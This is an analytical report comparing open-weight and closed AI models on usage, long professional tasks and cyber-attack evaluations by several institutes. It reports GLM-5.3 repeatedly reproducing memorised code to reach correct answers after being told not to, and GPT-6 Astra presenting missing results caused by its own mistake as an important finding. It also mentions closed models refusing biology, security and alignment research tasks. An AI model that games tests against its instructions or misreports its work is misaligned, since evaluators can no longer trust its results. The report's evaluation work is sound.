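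Fortuin and Fernandez (2026), in *Open-Source Agents vs Sonnet 4.6*, ran a more controlled comparison for Tessl, another company that sells tools for coding agents. They gave nearly 1,000 programming tasks to GLM-5.2, three other models that they class as open, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model attempted every task twice, once unaided and once with written guidance on the conventions to follow. They concluded that the gap between open and leading models had closed. But Sonnet 4.6 was four months old by then, and Anthropic already sold stronger models, including Claude Fable 5. An open-weight model that equals Sonnet 4.6 in June is still about four months behind, the same as Epoch AI's average for early 2026.

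None of these comparisons hid the models' names from the people who chose or used them. The best blind evidence on open and closed models still comes from the preference arenas, where votes on web pages put Kimi K3 first in July. A company could run a more useful test quite cheaply by randomly assigning models to tasks inside one harness, hiding which model handled each, and counting how often its engineers accept the work after a month.

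Without such tests, an impression deserves weight if it covers many tasks in the same harness and the closed model used for comparison is named. Brand names the models and describes real work, but the report is based on less than a week of use. SemiAnalysis's preference reflects a team's daily work, but its staff used Claude in Anthropic's own products.

Practitioners' opinions also deserve more weight if they have made predictions that could fail, even if some did. In February, Lambert expected coding to be the one area where open-weight models would stay close behind. That prediction held up well, as Kimi K3 led Arena's web development board five months later. Lambert's expected lag of six to nine months was too long for Kimi K3, by Lambert's own later estimate. In the spring, Lambert also predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would have trouble getting funding, possibly before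 the end of 2026, and that American open models would slowly regain users from early 2027.

### What usage data show

OpenRouter, which routes requests to hundreds of competing models, publishes the most quoted figures. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in mid-July, Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly tokens. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly text requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Mozilla says this was the first month in which an open model came first. Over August, eight of the top ten models by tokens were open-weight. Kilo reported that open-weight models handled 79.1% of all tokens on its own service in the week of 20 July.

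Users of these platforms aren't typical. People go to OpenRouter to compare models or switch between them, often to save money. A company that has settled on Claude or GPT usually buys it directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenRouter's rankings don't count tokens bought this way or use of the ChatGPT app.

SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks, a company that serves open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But the figures are five months apart in a market that was growing very fast, and the API is only part of OpenAI's business.

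Closed models account for a much larger share of spending than of tokens. In the broader Kilo traffic that Kondrashov describes, they handled 13% of tokens and took 80% of spending, which makes them about 26 times as expensive per token as other models. Kilo's own blog gives them 25% of tokens and 84% of spending, or about 16 times the price per token. Customers presumably thought the tasks they gave to closed models were worth the higher price.

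Token shares can also exaggerate how much work a model does. If an open-weight model and a closed model each handle 100 tasks, and the open-weight model uses three times as many tokens per task, it will account for 75% of the tokens but only half of the tasks.

Executives who explain the shift to open-weight models mostly cite price. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios that use had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Neither claimed that the cheaper models are as capable as the best ones.

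A simple calculation shows how open-weight models can gain users while falling further behind. Suppose that a customer pays for each attempt at a task and also bears a cost whenever the model gets it wrong:

expected cost = price of an attempt + chance of failure × cost of a failure

If an open-weight model costs $0.50 an attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, and a closed model costs $5 and succeeds 95% of the time, the open-weight model is the better buy whenever a failure costs less than $30. If failure costs are spread evenly between $0 and $100 across all tasks, the open-weight model is the better buy for 30% of them.

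A year later, the open-weight model succeeds 81% of the time at the same price. A new closed model succeeds 98% of the time but costs $8. The gap in success rates has grown from 15 percentage points to 17. Even so, the open-weight model is now the better buy for any task where a failure costs less than about $44, so its share of the tasks rises to 44%. Anyone looking only at usage would wrongly conclude that the open-weight model was catching up.

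A price increase can also reduce usage. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. If it lost users afterwards, that would not be evidence that its models had become worse.

People also choose open-weight models for reasons other than price or general ability. According to Brand, Hugging Face tried to use GPT and Claude to analyse a July attack on its systems by an AI agent. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used GLM, which Brand considers less capable. Limited supply can also reduce usage. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand.

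Low usage is just as hard to interpret, because a company may avoid a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. In 2025 a Western company could have avoided Chinese models because its lawyers worried about where the data would go, its purchasing department distrusted Chinese suppliers, or its staff had heard of ChatGPT but not Qwen. Running the weights on its own computers would have dealt with some of these worries, but that takes expensive hardware and people who can maintain it.

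Some use of open weights doesn't appear in these rankings. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on open weights, so programmers who choose Composer 2 are using a model derived from an open-weight one, perhaps without knowing it. Products like this are good evidence that open weights are a sound base for commercial work, but Cursor trained the model further, so Composer 2 is poor evidence about the original model.

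SlashData's 2026 developer survey for Mozilla, which was not limited to one platform, found that 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But these figures don't distinguish someone who runs a small model to sort emails from someone who relies on Kimi K3 all day. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, where real customers depend on them.

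Mozilla attributes that difference to tools rather than ability. Its evidence is reasonable, since only 17% of respondents said an open model's performance wasn't good enough, while 27% complained about the cost of computing and 23% about the difficulty of deployment. However, developers choose projects they expect a model to handle, and those who thought open models too weak for a job may never have tried one. The 17% figure probably understates how often a lack of ability keeps people on closed models, especially for the hardest work.

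## Studies of long and professional tasks

When a model has to do a whole piece of work, the best closed models can score two or three times as high as the best open-weight ones, as they did on Amazon's test of very long tasks. In studies where the time lag can be calculated, open-weight models are mostly about one to eight months behind, and the lag doesn't clearly grow as the tasks get longer.

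In a task study, evaluators give the model a job, such as repairing a program or writing a market analysis, instead of a set of questions. The model gets files and tools and can take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result. If it misreads a file early on, everything it builds on that file may be wrong. When the result is a program, evaluators usually run automatic tests on it. For reports and spreadsheets, they use a rubric, which is a list of what a good result must contain, or have an expert judge the work as a whole.

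Long-task studies are expensive, so they cover few tasks and few models, and many leave out either open-weight models or the older closed models needed to calculate the lag. In June 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task in AA-Briefcase, the set of simulated business projects, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026).

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages their successful times. It then runs an AI model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

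P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. DeepSeek R1, for example, had a horizon of 27 minutes. Its curve gives an 80% chance of success on 4.3-minute tasks and 24% on two-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The professionals start each task without background knowledge, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take two hours for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the project.

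In June 2025, METR published time horizons for six DeepSeek and Qwen models. The table gives the lag for the five that each had, when released, the longest horizon of any open-weight model in METR's data.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Horizon | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 minutes | GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) | 14.8 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5.2 minutes | GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) | 18.2 months |
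| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 18.5 minutes | o1-preview (22.1 minutes) | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 26.9 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (29.0 minutes) | 3.0 months |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | 31.2 minutes | o1 (39.2 minutes) | 5.7 months |

The long lags for the Qwen models are probably exaggerated, because the data include none of Meta's Llama models. The lag for DeepSeek V3 depends on a small difference in horizon. Its horizon was 15 seconds longer than that of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. If it had been slightly shorter than Sonnet's, the lag would have been 6.2 months.

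METR spent only about one working day trying to get the best performance from each model, less than it had spent on some earlier models. A better harness might have lengthened the open-weight models' time horizons and shortened the lags.

The last open-weight model METR added was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. Its time horizon was just under an hour, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 54 minutes and well below the 92 minutes of OpenAI's o3. The lag was 6.7 months counting from o3, or 8.4 months if Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts as a match.

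In early 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which uses a larger set of tasks, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the older ones. By May, METR had added several new closed models but no new open-weight ones, so the series doesn't include Kimi K3 or the other open-weight leaders of mid-2026. METR had also begun to warn that its measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short.

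### Mozilla's 4.4 months

Mozilla nevertheless used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It estimates that closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months they would grow by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. Mozilla gives the same ratio between the task lengths that closed and open-weight models can handle.

The measured ratios were larger. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, GPT-5 already had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, about 2.4 times as long. Earlier, o3's horizon had been 3 times that of the updated R1. Mozilla estimates that open-weight horizons double every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but a handful of old measurements is weak support for that projection.

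Mozilla's own doubling time gives a much longer lag if the calculation starts from Kimi K2 Thinking, which had a horizon of just under an hour in November 2025. At that rate, open-weight models would reach 12 hours, Mozilla's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, in January 2027, 11 months after Opus 4.6 came out. This calculation is also crude, because it depends on one model and mixes the two versions of METR's method, but it shows that the available data can support a lag of either four months or most of a year.

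Mozilla calls its method a simplified reproduction and lists Epoch AI's data among its sources. Its result agrees with Epoch AI's four-month average but is weak evidence that the same lag holds for long tasks. A post about the same data in *louismegatron's shortform* notes that version 1.1 contains no Chinese models.

Mozilla's explanation of the result is also misleading. Mozilla says either kind of model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve. But a model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of its 12-hour tasks, and it will still complete some that are much longer.

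### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 37% of such tasks (0.99^100), while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete only about 13%. This is why two models can seem equally good at short questions but perform very differently on long tasks.

Compounding errors can widen the score gap on longer tasks, but they don't necessarily lengthen the lag in time. If closed models took six months to improve from 98% to 99% success per step, an open-weight model at 98% is six months behind on a task of any length. The score gap shrinks again on very long tasks, because both models almost always fail over 500 steps.

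The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice they aren't. If they were, a model with R1's 27-minute horizon would complete 80% of tasks lasting 8.7 minutes and about 5% of tasks lasting two hours. METR's curve gives R1 an 80% success rate at 4.3 minutes and 24% at two hours, so R1 failed more short tasks and fewer long ones than the calculation predicts.

One reason is that a model can find and repair its mistakes. If it gets 98% of steps right and repairs half of its errors, it does as well as a model that gets 99% right. Another is that some tasks suit a model better than others. Suppose it makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 96% of steps right on the other half. It averages 98% per step, but it completes 51% of 100-step tasks, compared with 13% if it got 98% of steps right on every task. Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, as when a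 model misunderstands the request at the start or loses track of a long session, which users of open-weight models report.

METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This undermines louismegatron's suggestion that a cheap Chinese model can match an expensive closed one by trying each task twice. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in two tries 75% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern and even odds on the mixed tasks, it would do so 58% of the time, and no number of tries would raise that above 67%. The user would also need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

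METR's results for two models, both with wide margins of error, are too little evidence to tell whether open-weight models are behind mainly in reliability. If they were, their lag should be longer at METR's stricter 80% success level than at its 50% level. The updated R1's lag was longer, at 8.5 months instead of 5.7, but Kimi K2 Thinking was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at both levels.

### Office work

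AA-Briefcase tests open-weight models and many closed ones. A task may require a model to search hundreds of files, some of which contradict each other. The full collection includes more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 workplace chat messages. Artificial Analysis grades the work by combining a rubric for correctness with comparisons of analysis and presentation. In June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of tasks.

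GLM-5.2 came third in that first ranking, two days after Z.ai published its weights, and beat GPT-5.5. A month later, Kimi K3 scored 1543 against 1574 for Fable 5, the result that put Kimi K3's lag under two months. According to Artificial Analysis, the two were about equal on analysis, and Kimi K3 met 51% of the rubric's requirements against 56% for Fable 5. Kimi K3's presentation was weaker than that of several closed models, and it took about two and a half times as long as Fable 5 on each task.

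Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, extends this record. It scores 1672 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard. The first closed models to reach that level came out in September, so the lag is between five and nine weeks. Claude Opus 5, from July, scores 1653, and counting that as a match would make the lag little more than three months.

Open models look further behind when compared by score. The leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 1811, which is 139 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lead can't be compared directly with July's gap of 31 points, because Artificial Analysis has changed the test, but it shows how much closed models can gain in a few weeks.

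Kimi K3.1 Pro was almost level with the best closed models on two other tests of work with tools. 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it was rated 1846 on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, against 1866 for Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi K3 had been 312 points lower. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult jobs in a computer terminal, and Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 67%, the highest score it had recorded.

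Developers have had plenty of time to train for tasks like these. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) point out in *GDPx* that GDPval is more than a year old and that developers still report it when they launch new models. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, released its own test in November, with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance, biology and materials science. Specialist companies helped write the tasks.

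Open-weight models did much worse than the best closed model on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 12.0%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 2.7%. The two open-weight models had tied on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Their difference on *GDPx* is only five or six tasks and could be luck.

By 26 November, the gap was wider. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. No open-weight model on the leaderboard scored above 10.1%. The gap in underlying ability may be larger still, because some closed models lose points by refusing tasks in biology, security and alignment research for safety reasons. At launch, almost every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks, so those tasks could not show which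 was better.

GDPx can't yet be used to estimate how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, because its leaderboard contains only recent models. The lag for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would be quite different if a closed model from the spring scored 5% than if it scored 1%. SemiAnalysis could fix this cheaply by running a few older closed models.

### Decisions about cancer treatment

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care, which are professional tasks but not long ones. Most of the decisions came from treatment guidelines, and a program scored the answers to these against the guideline's next step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 37.2% of the guideline decisions right, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.1, got 32.5%. GPT-5.5 got 30.2%, which was statistically no better than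 GLM-5.1 or three other models that the paper lists as open-weight.

GLM-5.1 led on the other 419 decisions, which came from published cases of colorectal cancer, scoring 33.8% against 28.0% for Sonnet 4.6. This lead is weaker evidence than it seems, because answers were marked correct only if they matched the treatment the patient's doctors had chosen. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could be marked wrong for recommending standard treatment.

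Sonnet 4.6 came out two months before GLM-5.1, so the lag on the guideline decisions was at least about two months. It could be longer, because the study included only one older closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro committed to unsafe actions three to five times as often as the other seven models. A hospital could therefore reasonably prefer GLM-5.1 to a newer and generally stronger closed model for this narrow task, though none of the nine models was good enough to make the decisions alone.

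### Epoch AI's own work

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from the work of its own staff, such as designing charts, planning experiments and writing short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

Work that scored 65% still failed, because an employee who handed it in would have had to revise it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An automatic grader that checked only whether the experiment ran and the report had a conclusion could easily have passed this work.

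Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, even though the first two had the highest scores on the ECI. A top ECI score therefore does not guarantee work that Epoch AI would accept from its own staff.

Models can also rank differently on the index than on work tasks. In October, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Opus 5.5 for first place on the ECI and Fable 5.1 scored lower, but Fable 5.1 did as well as GPT-6 Astra on the staff tasks. There were only 11 tasks, so that could be chance. Still, an open-weight model that ties with an older closed one on an index might be much better or much worse than the closed model at a particular job.

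Epoch AI's published summaries don't mention any open-weight model in the results, so the staff tasks can't be used to estimate the lag. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro and two or three closed models from the past year on these tasks would provide one of the better measures available, because nobody outside Epoch AI is likely to have trained models for them.

### Whether longer tasks mean a longer lag

The score gap seems to widen as work becomes more complicated. In AA-Briefcase, stronger models met about 55% of the requirements that depended only on the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Artificial Analysis found that weaker models' scores fell more as the number of files rose. It grouped the models by ability, not by whether their weights were open, but a trailing open-weight model's scores should also fall more.

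The evidence doesn't show the same for the lag. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by about two months or less on long office tasks, which is at or below the low end of the range from the composite indices. Kimi K2 Thinking trailed by about seven or eight months on METR's tasks, but that was in 2025, and Moonshot's models have become much better at using tools since then. Ergo trailed by at most a little over seven months on Amazon's very long tasks, but it was not the best open-weight model on most other tests.

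Outside security work, where simulated network attacks raise separate problems, the lag probably depends more on how familiar open developers are with a kind of work than on how long the work takes. That would explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matched the leaders on GDPval-AA, while open-weight models scored about half as much as the leader or less on GDPx, which was new. This conclusion is tentative because nobody has tested open-weight and older closed models on short and long versions of the same kind of work and calculated the lag at each length.

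Work that lasts for weeks is still largely untested. AA-Briefcase sets its tasks within projects of several weeks, but Artificial Analysis runs each task separately, so a model never has to continue from its own earlier work. If a model made a bad assumption in a week-one task, the files it received for week two would not contain that mistake.

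## Cyber capability, measured by several independent bodies

Several evaluators have tested the computer security skills of the same open-weight models or successive versions of them. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan published results in 2026, as did Anthropic, Z.ai and several security firms. Their results imply that open-weight models trail closed ones by anywhere from zero to more than eight months, mostly depending on the task. Evaluators who gave the same model similar tasks got similar results, provided they set the model up properly.

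### Single tasks and a simulated network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on short and long security tasks. It reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the long ones.

The short test has 70 tasks, each of which needs a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or solving a problem in cryptography. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, in February. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, but only eight of the tasks are at the expert level, so the evidence is weakest for the hardest tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months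 older.

The long test, "The Last Ones", requires a model to carry out, without help, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, and its score is the average number of steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by more than seven months on this test, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model for security work even when it was new.

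The steps come in a fixed order, so one missing skill can greatly lower a model's score. A model that could do all 32 steps except step 12 would score 11 on the network, but 31 if the same steps were separate tasks. Something like this may have happened to GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the security knowledge for the next step or lost track of its plan. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

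AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It now concludes that the gap has narrowed to 4 to 7 months. V4 Pro's result on the network falls outside that newer range, so the narrowing is clearer for GLM-5.2 than for open-weight models in general.

In their joint assessment in July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step is the better measure of Kimi K3's ability. The test network is easier to attack than a real one because nobody is defending it and setting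 off alarms carries no penalty. The assessment predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model of December, so it doesn't show how that model would do.

AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but the cost of those tokens varied widely. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although extra tries help only if its failures are partly due to chance.

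### Building exploits

An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner didn't intend. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model can earn up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how much control its exploit gains when the grader runs it.

In July, CAISI used ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult security puzzles. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on the puzzles, against 48% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI combined these results with older security tests into a single ability score and found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. That is a lag of four months, compared with six for GLM-5.2's general ability. Opus 4.6 had also been the closest match to GLM-5.2 on AISI's 70 tasks, which is good evidence that the four-month figure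 is not due to either institute's choice of tests.

Z.ai then made a large advance with GLM-5.3, which it trained specifically to find vulnerabilities and announced on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 in October, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives the institute's scores alongside CAISI's and Z.ai's. The table shows these scores as percentages of the maximum.

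| Model | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Japan's institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June) | 21% | 24% | 21% | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July) | – | 32% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight, August) | about 61%, best of three tries | – | 52% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38% | – | 33% | – |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, April) | 41% | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted, April) | 57% | – | – | – |

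The best open-weight score more than doubled in about ten weeks. In July, Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models gained it in 20 on average. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 gained full control in seven tasks.

These scores put limits on the lag, although none of the evaluators calculated it. GPT-5.5 scored well above Kimi K3 and came out 95 days before Kimi K3's weights, so Kimi K3 was at least three months behind. GLM-5.3 scored well above GPT-5.5. Assuming that no earlier publicly available closed model beat GPT-5.5 on this test, the first one at GLM-5.3's level came out after GPT-5.5's release on 23 April, so GLM-5.3 was at most about four months behind.

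Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April and given only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes both models as strong at building complete exploits without human help. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises GLM-5.3's result as close to Mythos Preview's but not equal to it. Counting the result as a match would make the lag four to five months, but few people could use Mythos Preview, so it isn't part of the closed frontier.

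Anthropic had a reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 is, because it sells competing models and its study criticises Z.ai for releasing the weights without meaningful safeguards. But the Japanese institute and CAISI, which don't sell models, got similar results on exploit building.

Whether GLM-5.3 had passed Mythos Preview depends on how many tries are counted. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a score of 61%, above Mythos Preview's 57%, but counted the best of three tries at each task. The Japanese institute, which gave GLM-5.3 one try, and Z.ai reported similar scores, both below 57%. If CAISI's July score for Mythos Preview came from single tries, the lower scores are the fair comparison.

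Z.ai's own launch results suggested that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos 5, a later and stronger Anthropic model, at finding known vulnerabilities, but they also showed it far behind the best model at exploiting them. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model, reports a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding known vulnerabilities, and no more than 83.8% for any other model. The lowest CyberGym score in the page's table is 77.2%, so the test hardly separates the models any more. The gaps are wider on the table's two tests of building exploits. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, where the best model scored 78.0%, and 130 on ExploitGym with a six-hour limit, where the best model scored 293.

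### Getting the best out of an open-weight model

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model's best performance. Too little of it makes any model look weak, and the Japanese test shows how badly this can distort a result. In its first run, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so the new model appeared much worse at security work.

The institute found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it might have written working exploits that it didn't submit. The harness was also losing most of the model's reasoning between steps. The institute changed two settings that controlled whether the model could see its earlier reasoning and, with a third, told the model explicitly to use its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, but because the institute changed all three settings at once, it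 couldn't say which mattered most.

The same changes raised GLM-5.2 only from 2.80 to 3.37, so evaluators cannot add a standard correction to an open-weight model's score. Checking the logs for signs of failure, as the Japanese institute did, is more useful. The institute did not rerun Claude Opus 4.8 with new settings, and its score of 33% for the model is five points below CAISI's. GLM-5.3 is clearly ahead of Opus 4.8 on this test even if CAISI's higher figure is used.

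This problem, like the hosting faults in private tests, is likely to affect open-weight models more, because evaluators who run downloaded weights have to get the settings right on their own. AISI says it did no special tuning for the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly. Given the Japanese result, "slightly" looks like a guess. However, AISI's models clearly did submit their work, and its finding for GLM-5.2 agrees with CAISI's.

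A harness built for one job can matter more than the choice of model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the scores. On Semgrep's test of finding a common access-control flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and two setups of Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, but Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53 to 61%. On Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, the same as some closed setups, while Claude Opus solved 35 in a harness Graphistry designed. Neither company gave GLM-5.2 an equally specialised harness in these comparisons, so the results show parity between ordinary setups but not the most each model can do.

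People who have the weights can also use several models together. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on ten practice scenarios and found it weaker than GLM-5.1. But V4 Pro approached the scenarios differently, so the two models could do more together than either could alone. Measuring the lag one model at a time doesn't account for this. Closed models can be combined too, and without a test of combined closed models, it's unclear whether the gap would shrink.

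The government tests favour closed models in one respect. CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capability, but the public versions block some cyber tasks. The published lags therefore reflect the gap in the models' abilities, which is larger than the gap in what an ordinary user can get done.

### When a correct answer should count

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model still trails the leading ones. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress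 in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 is about eight and a half months behind if it has only now reached GPT-5.2's level, and less if it matches a later closed model.

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code memorized in training had helped the model. Comparing the altered program with a memorized original is much easier than finding the flaw from scratch. That test did not prohibit using memorized code. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and got the right answers.

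GLM-5.3 would get full credit for those runs if an evaluator marked only the answers, but none if the evaluator also checked whether it followed the instructions. Pogorelec doesn't report how many points it would lose under the stricter marking. The effect on the gap is also uncertain, because Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code as well. Memory could also help on ExploitBench, whose flaws are all publicly known. The Japanese institute warns that a model may have seen descriptions of them in training, so a high score is not evidence that it could find new ones.

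Scoring rules also affect results on defensive tasks. In the CTI-REALM test, a model reads a report about an attack, searches a company's logs and writes a rule to detect that attack in future. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 19 models it classes as open-weight and seven closed ones on the test's 50 tasks. The published rules allow 70 messages per task, and a model that runs out gets zero for the whole task, including the parts it had already done. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out on 12 tasks. With a higher limit, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62.

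With up to 300 messages, the highest scores were 0.74 for GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper relative of GLM-5.3, and 0.72 for Kimi K3. The best closed models, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, scored 0.71 and 0.69. Another run of GLM-5.3-flash scored only 0.70, so Garg and colleagues call this a tie. Running all 50 tasks cost $2 with GLM-5.3-flash and $50 with Opus 5.

They then rescored the stages of the work, because the original scores mostly reflected what a model had done or mentioned along the way. In one stage, the model has to identify the attacker's techniques. The original score gave credit for a correct technique anywhere in the model's output and didn't penalize wrong guesses. The new score counts only the techniques in the model's final rule. In another stage, the model searches the logs. It originally passed if two different searches found something, but the new score depends on whether it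 tested the search it submitted.

| Stage | Scoring | Median open-weight model | Median closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying techniques | Original | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Identifying techniques | New | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Searching the logs | Original | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Searching the logs | New | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Closed models overtook open-weight models at both stages. The original scores had penalised models that work briefly. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, passed the original check on searches in only 52% of tasks because it ran few searches, but in every task it had tested the search it submitted.

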